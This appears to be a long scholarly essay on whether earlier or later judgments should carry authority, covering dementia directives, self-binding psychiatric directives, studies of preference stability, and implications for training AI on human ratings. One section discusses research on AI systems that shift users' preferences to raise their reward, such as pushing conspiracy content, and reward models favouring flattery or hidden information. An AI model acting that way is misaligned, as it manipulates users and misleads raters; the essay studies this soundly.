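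On the integrity view, most of the human judgments used to train AI systems also lack special authority, because a contractor who ranks two answers for a stranger is not shaping their own life. Developers collect such rankings as evidence of what people want, and Dworkin thought that people are poor judges of their interests in circumstances they have never encountered. On this account, developers may replace old ratings when they have better evidence. A user's instructions about their own affairs have a stronger claim to authority.

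### Replies on behalf of the later self

Wijsbek (2022), in *On the Authority of Advance Euthanasia Directives for People with Severe Dementia*, separates three questions in this dispute: whether the patient is still the person who wrote the directive, whether that person could foresee what living with dementia would be like, and, if so, whether they had the authority to decide against the wishes of the patient they would become. Dresser, one of Dworkin's main critics, has raised doubts on all three points.

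Her doubt about identity dates from 1986. On one influential theory, someone remains the same person over time through psychological connections such as memory and personality. If dementia has destroyed nearly all of Margo's, then a different person wrote her directive, and it has no more authority over her than a stranger's would. Dworkin believed that a person survives even the most serious dementia, but he admitted that many of his conclusions would be wrong if that belief was.

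This is probably the weakest of the three objections, because if Margo is literally a new person, it is hard to explain why she still owns the earlier Margo's savings. It also doesn't settle the question about treatment. The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, argued that someone who turns into a being that is no longer a person keeps something like a property right over that being, much as people can decide what happens to their corpse. The difficulty with this comparison is that Margo, unlike a corpse, can still enjoy painting.

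Dresser (2018), in *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives*, points out that people often overestimate how badly an illness would affect their well-being and that patients often adapt. Her argument about a directive's authority would apply even to people who had predicted everything correctly. By the time a directive takes effect, the patient may have forgotten the values behind it and may care about other things. A treatment decision can only affect the patient's life from then on, and doctors and families have a duty to protect vulnerable people from harm. Dresser would therefore not allow a directive to end the life of a patient with dementia unless something clearly threatened the patient's present well-being.

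Dworkin could reply that preserving the sailor's boat satisfies a past interest now, but saving the boat doesn't require anyone to die. The encyclopedia entry argues that when an earlier self's interests conflict with a patient's interest in staying alive, it matters how much each would be harmed. A period of dementia at the end can do only limited damage to an otherwise successful life, while the patient stands to lose everything they still have.

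Putting present interests first doesn't always mean more treatment. In *Bioethical Issues of Aging II*, Dresser compared two illnesses that Margo might get. Antibiotic tablets would probably cure pneumonia with little discomfort, and Dresser questioned whether Margo's family should be free to refuse them. Dresser thought chemotherapy for cancer was probably not in Margo's interest, because it might offer a 50% chance of another year but about 80% of patients her age would suffer burdensome side effects. Dresser has a fairly specific directive of her own, although it contains "a lot of question marks".

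In *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999), the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska keeps much of Dworkin's framework but disputes his claims that patients with dementia can't have critical interests and have lost the capacity for autonomy. Dworkin's idea of autonomy combines two abilities, having values and acting on them in a complicated world. Alzheimer's disease can damage the second long before the first. A patient with little short-term memory may be unable to plan a family visit but still believe that family matters more than anything else.

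As Carter explains, Jaworska uses three signs to tell valuing from merely wanting. People think they are right about what they value, their self-respect depends on it, and they think it matters apart from any pleasure it gives them. If Margo is ashamed when a painting goes badly, and thinks it should be done properly even on days when she doesn't enjoy it, then she values painting. She needs someone to buy the paint, but Jaworska would say she still has the part of autonomy that matters most, so her present values should guide the people who help her.

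This makes the answer depend on the patient. If a woman who once valued independence above everything has lost that commitment and now cares most about her family, Jaworska would set aside her old refusal. Jaworska's argument would not apply to a patient who has pleasant experiences but no longer values anything, though Dresser's still would.

A defender of Dworkin could reply that these new values aren't the patient's own. Carter compares them with opinions that someone expresses on a powerful hallucinogenic drug, which nobody would want to be held to afterwards. But healthy people also abandon values that once seemed essential. At 18, Carter sang in a band and was certain that life would be incomplete without a chance at a music career, but that belief later faded. A break with past values is therefore poor evidence that a new value isn't genuine. Carter concludes that directives are useful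 but that good evidence about the patient's present wishes should be able to override them.

I find it hard to see how a rule could settle every case of this kind.

Dworkin, Dresser and Jaworska agree that people who are still competent should be able to overrule their own earlier judgments. The same normally applies to the principals of an AI system. The difficult cases are those where something has compromised the later judgment.

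### People who want their earlier judgment to win

Some people expect their later judgment to be worse and want others to ignore it. In a *self-binding directive*, a psychiatric patient agrees in advance to hospital admission and treatment that they expect to refuse during a future crisis. The patient cannot revoke the directive during that crisis. *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* traces its other name, the Ulysses contract, to Homer's hero, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could not follow the Sirens, and told them to ignore his pleas for release. According to *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, Dutch law explicitly provides for these directives, while German law does not.

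In *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder*, Gergel and Owen (2015) explain why someone with bipolar disorder might rationally choose forced treatment in advance. The person may know that another episode of mania will almost certainly do them enormous damage, and may prefer forced treatment even though it can be traumatic.

Many people with the disorder seem to agree. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) reports on a British survey in which 77% of 932 respondents thought a self-binding statement was a good idea. The researchers examined the reasons that 565 of them gave. Of the 463 supporters in this group, 89% said illness distorted their thinking. One wrote, "It is my well views and opinions that should be acted upon." Of the 65 opponents, 40% said their thinking when unwell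 was still valid.

Fewer than 6% of the people invited completed the survey, so it can't show how common these views are among patients in general. But many respondents knew what they were agreeing to, because about a third of the 565 had been in hospital against their will. This was more common among supporters (36%) than opponents (25%).

These directives have an advantage over Margo's because the people who write them have usually been through the illness and recovered. They don't have to imagine it, and they can revise the directive before the next episode. People don't recover from advanced dementia, so they can't report afterward whether their directive was right.

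Timing is the main difficulty. Treatment prevents the most harm early in an episode, when the patient may still be competent. If doctors step in then, they may overrule a genuine change of mind, which even Dworkin would respect. If they wait until the patient has clearly lost capacity, much of the harm may already have happened. Even if the directive describes the warning signs, someone still has to recognise them.

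### When the system can change the person

Carroll and colleagues begin with a similar case. Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget all that and order fast food. If Alice has simply changed her mind, Dworkin's argument favours the later request. But the assistant may have learned in training that soothing her worries about health made her more satisfied than encouraging her to eat well, in which case it partly caused her new judgment.

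The usual mathematical model of a system that learns from rewards is a *Markov decision process*. At each step, the system takes an action in its current state, which leads to a new state with some probability. A reward function scores each step, and the system tries to get the highest expected total. The model assumes that the reward function never changes.

In a *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*, the person's state of mind, written θ (theta), can change as well. Each θ has its own reward function, so the same person can give the same action different scores at different times. The system's action affects both the next state and the next θ. Carroll and colleagues include beliefs and emotions in θ along with preferences, because current methods of learning from human judgments can't reliably separate them. A change in θ may therefore reflect a lasting change in what the person values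 or only a bad mood.

If R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ) is the score that a person in state of mind θ would give to a step, developers could have the system maximise any of these totals:

- Initial preferences: the sum of R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ₀), where θ₀ is the person's state of mind at the start.
- Current preferences: the sum of R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θₜ), where θₜ is their state of mind at each step.
- Final preferences: the sum of R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ_H), where θ_H is their state of mind at the end.

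The paper compares them using Bob, whom a system can either show conspiracy theories or leave alone. If it shows him the theories, he believes them, and if it leaves him alone, he goes back to his natural state. Unconvinced Bob gives each showing a score of −100, while convinced Bob gives it +100. Suppose, to keep the sums simple, that leaving him alone always scores 0. Showing him conspiracy theories ten times in a row then scores:

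| Preferences that count | Bob starts unconvinced | Bob starts convinced |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | −1,000 | +1,000 |
| Current | +800 | +1,000 |
| Final | +1,000 | +1,000 |

A system that follows current preferences will convert Bob, because it loses 100 on the first showing, while he still objects, and gains 100 on each of the other nine. Carroll and colleagues think recommender systems trained on clicks work roughly this way, because they count each click as it happens. Final preferences are even easier to exploit. Bob scores every showing, including the first, after he has been convinced, so the system gains by converting him even if there is only one step.

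Training the system on Bob's initial preferences protects him if he starts out unconvinced. If he is already convinced, the system will keep him that way, and will try to convert him back if he recovers. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. They give the more ordinary example of Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot trained on his initial preferences. If Charlie approves of his own unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot may encourage them, even if he would have come to question them without it.

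Ratings of language models fit more than one row of the table. Raters judge an answer after reading it, so Carroll and colleagues place the standard method closest to final preferences. This can reward a model for flattering raters or hiding information from them. But the ratings are also advance judgments about the answers the finished model will give to other people. Developers can therefore face both manipulation during training and outdated judgments afterwards.

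Fixing a judgment in advance protects it from manipulation, because the system can't raise its score by changing Bob's mind later. But the system also gains nothing by accepting his correction when he has learned something new. Whether it is good to keep the original judgment depends on whether it was right, which the score doesn't show.

A fixed judgment also doesn't stop the system from changing people as a side effect. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a character named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. Once he becomes one, he hates it. A system that follows his initial preferences will push him into poetry and keep him there, even though by then he would score every step at −10.

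Collecting new judgments from time to time may not solve the problem if the system has already influenced the people who give them. Once Bob has come to believe conspiracy theories, he will ask for more of them when developers ask what he wants, so the new data will reinforce the original mistake.

Developers could try to count only the changes that would have happened without the system. This requires knowing how a person would have developed on their own, and it gives up any chance of the system helping them do better. A stricter rule would let the system act only if the person would prefer the result to the system doing nothing, in every state of mind they might reach. Showing Bob anything would fail this test. Carroll and colleagues compared eight such objectives and found that each either allowed harmful influence or was too cautious to be practical. A rule against all influence would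 stop a chatbot from manipulating Charlie, but also from giving him therapy.

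## How much people's judgments change over time

If a person's earlier and later judgments agree, it doesn't matter which has authority. To find out how often they differ, researchers ask people a question, wait, and ask it again. Most of this research comes from medicine, where patients have answered the same questions about end-of-life treatment weeks, months or years apart. More recently, researchers have repeated the kind of moral questions developers could use to train an AI system, and people changed some of their answers within days.

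*Response instability* means giving different answers to the same question at different times. One possible cause is *preference drift*, a lasting change in what a person prefers. But someone who finds two options about equally good may choose differently from day to day without any change in what they care about.

### Asking patients again

*Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 59 articles, of which 24 gave usable figures. In 17 of the 24, more than 70% of preferences stayed the same. Refusals of treatment were generally more stable than requests for it, and seriously ill patients changed their preferences less than older people without a serious illness. Only nine of the studies looked at changes in patients' health, and they found no consistent link between those changes and changes in preferences. The studies measured stability in such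 different ways that the reviewers could not combine the results into one estimate.

Individual studies suggest that the length of the wait makes surprisingly little difference:

| Time between answers | Who answered | Same answer both times |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | Patients with advanced cancer | 81% |
| 18 months | Older people in Spain | 86% |
| 6 years | Older Americans imagining severe disability | 86% |
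| 6 years | Older Americans imagining severe pain | 76% |

The cancer figure comes from *The Stability of Treatment Preferences Among Patients With Advanced Cancer* and the Spanish one from *Stability over time in the preferences of older persons for life-sustaining treatment*. The American figures come from *National End-of-Life-Treatment Preferences are Stable Over Time* (Skolarus, Lin and colleagues, 2022), which compared the answers that about 600 people gave in 2012 and 2018. If preferences drifted steadily, these people's answers should have matched their earlier ones much less often after six years than the cancer patients' did after a month. The comparison is rough because the studies used different questions and different participants, but it shows no sign of steady drift.

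Agreement can look high simply because most people give the same answer. About 84% of older Americans rejected life-prolonging treatment in the disability scenario. If everyone answered at random with those odds, 73% of people would still give the same answer twice. *Kappa* corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Calculated from the American figures and the national percentages, it is about 0.5 for disability and 0.4 for pain. So a person's answer in 2012 only moderately predicted their answer in 2018.

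The most reassuring result comes from a Dutch study, *Stability of end-of-life preferences in relation to health status and life-events* (van Wijmen, Pasman and colleagues, 2018), which followed 5,726 people with advance directives for six years. Every 18 months, participants reported in a questionnaire whether they had been through a major event, such as an illness or a death in the family, and whether it had changed their views about the end of life. Each time, 97% to 98% of those who had been through one said that their views were the same or had become stronger.

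However, the respondents were judging their own consistency, and nobody compared their old answers with their new ones. That is a serious weakness if, as Dresser said, many people whose preferences have changed don't realize it. The respondents had also joined either a right-to-die association or a Christian patients' association, so they probably held firmer views than most people. Only 7% of the Dutch population had a directive. In each period, 6% to 10% of the right-to-die members who had been through a major event revised their directive or wrote a new one, although only about 3% reported a change of view or doubts. Some of those who made changes may have been restating the same wishes more clearly.

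In *The stability of care preferences following acute illness*, Etkind, Lovell and colleagues (2020) gave three questionnaires over six months to frail older people in London who had recently been acutely ill. Participants rated the importance of six goals from 0 to 4, and the researchers called a rating stable if it never moved by more than one point. 86% of participants gave stable ratings to being comfortable, but only 61% did so for extending life. Participants also named their most important goal, and 82% of them changed it at least once.

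These figures partly reflect the scale. Most participants gave every goal except extending life a 3 or a 4, and a move between 3 and 4 counts as stable. Ratings for extending life clustered at both ends of the scale, which left more room for large moves. Naming a top goal is much harder when five goals seem important. Participants picked a different top goal 66% of the time, compared with the 83% expected if they had chosen among the six goals at random.

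A directive that rates comfort as very important will therefore probably still reflect the person's views six months later, but one that ranks comfort above staying out of hospital may not. This complicates AI training because developers often ask people which of two answers is better, even when both are good, and that comparison is more like the ranking than the ratings.

Participants were also poor at predicting whether their preferences would change. In interviews, some expected their preferences to stay the same but then gave unstable answers, while others expected to change and did not. This is another reason to be careful with the Dutch figures.

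### Why a newer review found more change

*Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) examined 25 newer studies with 5,711 patients and came to nearly the opposite conclusion from the 2014 review. In 10 of those studies, at least half the patients changed their preferences. The paper recommends that doctors prepare patients and families to decide when the time comes, instead of relying on wishes recorded earlier.

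The two reviews measure stability differently. Auriemma and colleagues used the share of patients, or of preferences, that stayed the same, while Murali and colleagues counted a patient as unstable if they changed at least once during the study. By that second definition, a patient who refuses a ventilator in six interviews and accepts it in one is unstable, despite giving the same answer 86% of the time. When a study reported several figures, Murali and colleagues also used the one that showed the most change. But a few studies counted patients who had dropped out as stable, which would overstate stability.

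Another problem with the newer definition is that patients have more chances to give a different answer when researchers ask more often. Seven of the 12 studies with more than two assessments found that most patients changed their answers, compared with only three of the 13 studies with two assessments.

This could happen even if nobody's preferences changed. Suppose a patient has a fixed preference between two options, but on each occasion there is a 10% chance that they give the other answer, perhaps because they misread the question or are having a bad day. The patient looks stable only if all the answers match. With n assessments and a chance p of giving the other answer:

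share who look unstable = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − pⁿ

| Assessments | Share who look unstable when p = 10% |
|---|---|
| 2 | 18% |
| 3 | 27% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 7 | 52% |

Between two and seven assessments, the share rises by about 7 percentage points with each extra assessment. Murali and colleagues found the same slope (β = 0.07) in the 15 studies they rated as good. The match is partly luck, since their estimate could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 12 points. But the match means their main statistical result would look much the same if no patient had ever changed their mind.

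Real changes in preference are hard to separate from random answers. *Instability in End-of-Life Care Preference Among Heart Failure Patients* (Malhotra, Hu and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial in Singapore in which 200 patients were interviewed every four months for up to two years. In that time, 64% changed their preferred type of care at least once. If every patient had given seven interviews, a 14% chance of a stray answer each time would have produced the same figure. Some patients gave fewer, so the chance would have to be higher. The changes went in both directions, as random answers would. But patients who had discussed their wishes with their surrogate were more likely to move away from aggressive treatment, which suggests that some of the changes were real.

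Other studies also found more change than this kind of noise can easily explain. If patients answer a question with two possible answers at two assessments, random departures from a fixed preference can't make more than half of them look unstable. Yet in three studies with only two assessments, more than half did. In two of these studies, patients had thought about and discussed their wishes for future treatment between the assessments, as part of advance care planning, which may well have changed their minds.

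Some changes in judgment are probably real but temporary. Murali and colleagues found studies that linked such changes to distress, hopelessness or a poor understanding of the illness. They also mention a study in which researchers asked terminally ill patients about their will to live every 12 hours and found that it rose and fell with their health and emotions. A patient who sincerely refuses treatment while feeling hopeless may not want doctors to act on that refusal a few days later.

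If most changes were lasting, longer studies should have found more of them. Murali and colleagues found no such pattern, but with only 15 studies they could not rule out an increase of about 8 percentage points a year.

Results on where patients want to die vary even more. An earlier review, *Heterogeneity and changes in preferences for dying at home*, found that 20% of 1,395 patients had changed their minds, but the figure in individual studies ranged from 2% to 80%. A policy brief from the medical school Duke-NUS describes a study of 466 people with advanced cancer, in which more than a quarter changed their preferred place of death every six months.

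Noise makes the rarer answer look less stable, so it can also make requests for treatment look less stable than refusals. In the American study, 92% of people who had refused treatment in the disability scenario refused it again. The overall figure of 86% implies that only about half of those who had wanted treatment asked for it again. People may hold such wishes less firmly, but noise alone could produce a similar result. If only 7% of people truly wanted treatment, and everyone had a 10% chance of giving the wrong answer each time, about 16% would ask for treatment, most of them by mistake, and only 42% of this group would ask for it again.

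### Repeating moral questions within days

The evidence closest to AI training comes from experiments about allocating donated kidneys. There are too few for everyone who needs one, and researchers have proposed using the public's moral judgments to help decide who should get them.

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) showed people pairs of fictional patients and asked which should receive the only available kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the order of the patients and of their details shuffled to make the repeats harder to recognise. The researchers analysed responses from 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second.

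A participant's stability on a repeated pair is the share of the time they chose the patient they picked more often. Someone who picks the same patient eight times out of ten is 80% stable. On easy pairs, where nearly everyone agreed, average stability was 99% or more. In one hard pair from the second study, Patient A had waited longer and had an elderly dependent, but Patient B would gain 20 years of life instead of 10 and could work more hours. People chose A 53% of the time, and average stability was 86%. On the other two hard pairs, it was 86% and 88%.

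Carelessness does not seem to be the main reason. The second study asked participants to confirm each choice, and they changed it less than 2% of the time. They also spent longer on answers that departed from their usual choice. On the hard pair above, these averaged 13.7 seconds, compared with 9.1 seconds for their usual answer.

This fits a common theory of decision-making that *ResponseRank* (2025) uses to learn how strongly people prefer one option over another. In this theory, a person gathers evidence until it is strong enough to settle the choice, so people answer faster when their preference is stronger. Boerstler and colleagues also estimated how much weight each participant gave to each feature. The closer two patients were to a tie under those weights, the less stable the participant's choice was.

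Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a larger version with 404 people, who each completed three to five sessions. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, described by eight features, including years of life gained, past violent crimes and the number of children who depended on the patient. Six pairs appeared twice in every session. In one of those six pairs, Patient A was obese and had no children. Patient B had a normal weight and three children, but had committed two serious crimes and had one drink a day before diagnosis. Everything else was equal.

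On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. These are percentages of answers, so the percentage of people who were unstable could be higher. Participants changed their answers more often on pairs with more trade-offs.

The 20% rate on the hardest pairs is higher than it sounds, because nobody can depart from their more common answer more than half the time. Someone who tossed a coin for every answer would do so only about 34% of the time on average over six answers, and 38% over ten. So the participants' rate was more than half what coin tosses would produce.

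### Ratings of AI answers

The little evidence available does not suggest that people are more consistent when they rate ordinary AI answers than when they face a hard moral problem like kidney allocation. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people returned after three days to compare the same AI answers again. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. If the changes were pure noise, people would be choosing the answer they liked less about 20% of the time. By comparison, the contractors who trained OpenAI's model agreed with each other 73% of the time, though they were judging different material.

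Ten people is a very small sample. Slight preferences were also much less consistent than strong ones, so the researchers tested their models only on comparisons that a participant had originally marked "much better".

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) looked for inconsistency in existing training data. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training with a reward model. Most datasets don't repeat questions, so the researchers compared the scores each person gave on similar prompts. In the PRISM dataset, the typical rater's scores differed by at least 15 points on more than half of these pairs. In another dataset, PluriHarms, they differed by that much on about a third. Some of these differences may have been justified, since the prompts were similar but not identical.

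### Whether people change how they decide

A person can change a few answers while still weighing considerations in the same way. To look for changes in how people weighed them, both kidney studies fitted a separate statistical model to each participant's answers in each session. They then checked how often a person's models from different sessions would choose the same patient, using pairs of patients the person might never have seen.

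In the second study by Boerstler and colleagues, two such models agreed on about 80% of pairs. Some of the disagreement comes from the models' own errors, since a model that learns from at most 60 answers will make mistakes even about someone who never changes. To measure this, the researchers simulated a perfectly consistent participant who always chose whoever had waited longest, used the number of elderly dependents to break ties, and then went through the other features in a fixed order. Models of different sessions with this participant agreed only 89% of the time.

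More than half of the apparent change could therefore come from fitting models to too little data. The rest may reflect real changes in how people decide, or random answers, which would make the models differ even if a person's values stayed the same. Real participants may also have followed rules that were harder to learn than the imaginary participant's.

Models of different people agreed 73% of the time, only slightly less often than models of the same person from different sessions. This comparison exaggerates how similar people are to each other, because the models of different people used answers from all of each person's sessions and so contained fewer errors than the single-session models.

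Keswani and colleagues corrected for chance agreement with a measure similar to kappa. If two models agree on 80% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, they score 0.6. The scores fell as the time between sessions grew, with a correlation of −0.12. Pure noise would not produce this pattern, because a random answer is as likely after one day as after eight. This is therefore the best sign of drift in either study, but it is weak, because the correlation accounts for only about 1.4% of the variation in the ranking of the scores.

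### Four kinds of participant

Keswani and colleagues then divided participants into four groups, according to whether their repeated answers and their fitted models were more or less stable than the median:

| Repeated answers | Fitted models | Participants | How they decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Used few features, and relied more on the most important one over time |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Began with more features, then also narrowed down |
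| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Used many features throughout |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used the most features, and kept shifting weight between them |

The size of the groups does not show how common instability is, because a split at the median always puts about half the participants on each side. The second measure may also be flawed. The paper defines a participant's score as the sum of the agreement between each session and the next, so someone who attended three sessions has two figures to add, while someone who attended five has four. Some participants may therefore have been classed as unstable simply because they missed sessions.

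Similar caution applies to the shifting weights in the last group. The researchers measured the shifts by adding up the squared changes from one session to the next, which gives a total that can only rise. Errors in the fitted models would also add to it.

Even a clear pattern can have more than one explanation. People who gradually relied on fewer features may have been getting tired, and developers should then probably prefer their earlier, more careful answers. Or they may have been working out what mattered to them, which would make their later answers better. People who kept using many features might not have formed a settled view yet, or they might have thought that a decision about someone's life deserved attention to every detail. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the choices alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

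### What unstable answers do to a trained model

To see how much this matters for AI, Keswani and colleagues trained a small neural network on 80% of each person's answers and tested it on the rest. Its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. They also trained the language model GPT-2 on everyone's answers together. This gap was only 5 points for GPT-2, but it made more mistakes than the small network for every group.

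Predictions also got worse with time. The researchers trained a network on one session and tested it on the later ones. For the people who were unstable on both measures, its errors increased significantly across the later sessions when it was trained on the first, third or fourth session, but not clearly when it was trained on the second.

However, after training on the first session, errors for this group rose by only about 4 percentage points at most over the rest of the study. The group's error rate was already about 10 points higher than the most stable group's at the start, so most of the problem was there from the beginning. These people were hard to predict because their way of deciding was complicated or because their answers were noisy, and no model can reliably predict answers that a person wouldn't reliably repeat.

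These results cover a very short period, which left little time for anyone's values to change. Participants who completed all five sessions took a little over eight days on average. They were also members of the public judging imaginary patients, and doctors with a real kidney to allocate might be more consistent, or at least more careful. Of the 1,410 people who started, 1,227 passed the attention checks, 404 of those completed at least three sessions, and only 132 completed all five. Those who stayed were probably more conscientious than those who left, so people's judgments may be less stable than these results suggest.

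### Telling drift from noise

Asking people the same question twice can help show whether a group's preferences are drifting. Suppose again that each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong. If nobody's preference changes, 18% of people will give two different answers, whether the questions are a minute or a year apart. If 10% of people also change their preference during the year, about 24% will give different answers a year apart. Researchers can therefore use a short gap to estimate noise, then check whether more people change their answers over a longer gap, which would suggest drift.

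*Time after time, the best–worst scaling method is more reliable than ranking* uses the first half of this approach. It measures people's basic values twice within minutes. Their values are very unlikely to change in that time, so any difference probably comes from the method of asking. Keswani and colleagues had the data for the full comparison, because their six repeated pairs appeared twice in each session as well as in different sessions. But their stability score combines all these answers, so it doesn't separate changes within a session from changes between sessions.

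Asking people the same question three times also helps distinguish random variation from a lasting change of mind. If a person's preference is fixed and their answers vary at random, the answer that differs from the other two is equally likely to be the first, second or third. If they made a single lasting change, it can't be the second. So if many patients in a group refuse, then accept, then refuse again, most of them probably haven't had a lasting change of mind, although some may have changed their minds temporarily, such as during a bad week.

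Neither test works well for one person. Suppose a rater chooses answer A in the first three sessions and answer B in the last two, and each choice has a 10% chance of being an error. The best guess about what they prefer now depends on how often people's preferences really change. If there is a 5% chance of a lasting change between sessions, the rater probably prefers B now (about 84%). If the chance is 0.5%, they probably still prefer A (about 62%). The five answers are the same in both cases, so a developer has to get the rate of change from other evidence.

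Asking people more often would help, but it might also affect their answers. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) describes research showing that making a choice can change what people prefer, mostly when their initial preference was weak or uncertain. Answers are also least stable in these cases.

The most direct way to find out why people changed their answer is to ask them. Researchers have rarely done this, even in medicine. *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time* (Robinson, Dewhurst and colleagues, 2025) found 39 studies of how older people's preferences change. Most only measured the changes, and just three were qualitative studies that followed people over time. People's explanations can be wrong, but they might at least help distinguish "I had forgotten about the children" from "I was tired".

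Whether the changes are noise or drift matters for training because the remedies conflict. If they are noise, developers should give every answer equal weight, or use training methods that tolerate wrong labels. Giving recent answers more weight would waste good data. If the changes are drift, developers should give recent answers more weight and eventually discard old ones, because an average of them all would not reflect the person's current judgments.

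Changes in individual judgments matter less when developers pool answers from many people. In the American survey, 24% of the people interviewed twice changed their answer to the pain scenario over six years, but the national share who wanted treatment barely moved, from 27.4% to 27.0%, because changes in opposite directions cancelled out. An AI system could rely on old judgments like these for years if it follows the general view of a large group, but not if it acts for a particular patient.

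Developers could also drop the unstable answers, as *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did when it tested models only on strong preferences. This makes the data cleaner, but a system trained only on easy cases would have to guess at the hard ones, which Boerstler and colleagues point out are the most informative about where a person draws the line. They suggest that a model should represent when a person is undecided. For the pair of kidney patients that split participants almost evenly, it could then report that people have no settled preference, so that someone can look for a better reason to choose.

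## How well people judge situations they have not met

People can give the same answer every time and still be wrong about a situation they have never been in, such as life on dialysis. To find such mistakes, researchers have to compare what people expect with what people in that situation experience.

### Three errors of imagination

*Affective forecasting* means predicting one's own feelings. According to *Biased Affective Forecasting*, people can generally tell whether an event will feel good or bad, and even whether it will make them angry or afraid. They are worse at predicting how strong the feeling will be and how long it will last. *Does subjective socioeconomic status moderate the effect of basic psychological need satisfaction* describes the usual error, *impact bias*, in which people expect good events to make them happier, and bad events to make them sadder, than they do. One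 reason is that people think about the event and forget everything else that will be going on. For example, someone who imagines going blind thinks about the darkness, but not about the music, phone calls and meals that would still be part of their life.

*Projection bias* means assuming that future preferences will resemble present ones more than they will. People tend to know which way their preferences will change but underestimate how far. *Assessing Projection Bias in Consumers’ Food Preferences* gives the example of hungry shoppers, who buy too much because they expect to stay hungry. Economists write the error like this:

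predicted value = (1 − α) × value in the future state + α × value in the present state

If α is 0, the prediction is perfect, and if α is 1, the person expects no change. Suppose a sandwich is worth 10 to a shopper now and will be worth 2 after dinner. With α = 0.5, the shopper expects it to be worth 6 after dinner, and so buys several.

In a similar error, the *hot-cold empathy gap*, people who are calm underestimate how much strong bodily and emotional states, such as thirst, fear or craving, would change what they want. *fMRI evidence of a hot-cold empathy gap* mentions smokers who, when they had no craving, underestimated how much they would value a cigarette during one. They had presumably all had cravings before, so people cannot always imagine a state they have been in.

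The patient who refused ventilation may have made two of these errors when writing the directive, by overestimating how miserable a few days on the machine would be and underestimating how badly a person who can't breathe wants air. Both errors make a refusal more likely, but the first is a better reason to set it aside, because the refusal then rests on a factual mistake. A patient who underestimated the desperation for air might still want doctors to ignore it, as people who write self-binding directives do.

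*Negative Valence Effect in Affective Forecasting* notes that recent work has found problems with the methods used in research on impact bias. Moeck, Grewal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life* that several studies tested specific and often rare events, such as election results. The questions asked before and after an event also have to match. If researchers ask voters how they would feel about losing an election, and afterwards ask how happy they are in general, some of the difference will come from the change of question. Studies of illness are closer to the decisions in an advance directive.

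### How healthy people imagine illness

*Decision-making strategies* reports two studies in which people rated a state of health on a scale from 0 (death) to 1 (perfect health). Dialysis patients rated their lives at 0.56, while healthy people guessed 0.39. People with a colostomy, an opening in the belly through which waste passes into a bag, rated theirs at 0.92, while people without one guessed 0.80.

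The healthy people were right that both conditions make life worse, but they overestimated how much. They put the loss from dialysis at 0.61, about 40% more than the patients did, and the loss from a colostomy at 0.20, two and a half times the patients' figure. Relatives tend to make the same error when judging for a patient. *The economics of decision-making in dementia care and related life-limiting illness* (2026) finds that surrogates rate patients' quality of life lower than the patients do.

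These comparisons are between different people, and the patients who could answer had survived and were well enough to take part. Evidence that the same people change their view is more convincing. The Hospitalist's *Uncertain Prognosis* (2006) describes a study in which patients became more willing, with each month they took part, to accept a treatment that would leave them disabled. More than half had living wills, and these patients were more likely to prefer death to disability. If they came to accept disability as others did, the patients who had put their wishes in writing had the most to revise.

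People who are ill may still misjudge illnesses they have not had. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* (Sviri, Nagata and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which most seriously ill patients rated incontinence, needing a breathing or feeding tube to live, and needing care from others as equal to or worse than death. Many of them were probably imagining at least some of these states. They may have been right, since some states are that bad, but the ratings of people with colostomies give reason for doubt. Most people would presumably expect to hate wearing a colostomy bag, yet those who wear one rate their lives almost as highly as life in perfect health.

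### Mistake or disagreement

The gap between healthy people's judgments and patients' does not prove that the healthy people are wrong. Patients may have lowered their standards. If a good day used to mean a walk in the hills and now means not feeling sick, a patient can report many good days and still be worse off than that number suggests. Or patients may have stopped caring about things that healthy people still care about, and a healthy person may not want to stop caring about them.

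A teacher might sign a directive refusing treatment if a stroke ever takes away her language. She might expect to be cheerful afterwards and to enjoy the garden, and still not want that life. Telling her about cheerful stroke patients would not change her mind, because she already expects to be like them. She would have predicted her experiences correctly and would be protecting what Dworkin calls a critical interest.

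According to *Decision-making strategies*, the gap between healthy people's ratings and patients' ratings shrank in one experiment when researchers directed healthy people's attention to the ways they might adapt to an illness or disability. Someone who simply had different values from patients would have no reason to change their answer. So at least part of the gap seems to come from a failure of prediction rather than a difference in values, although some participants may have raised their ratings because they guessed what the researchers wanted.

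A more direct test would ask healthy people how patients rate their own lives and how they themselves would rate living that way. Someone who badly misjudges the patients' ratings needs information. But if someone predicts them correctly and still gives a low rating, that person disagrees with the patients about what makes a life good, and the patients' ratings give doctors no reason to override the person's directive. Neither advance directives nor ratings of AI answers normally include the first question.

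### Chemotherapy and hospital stays

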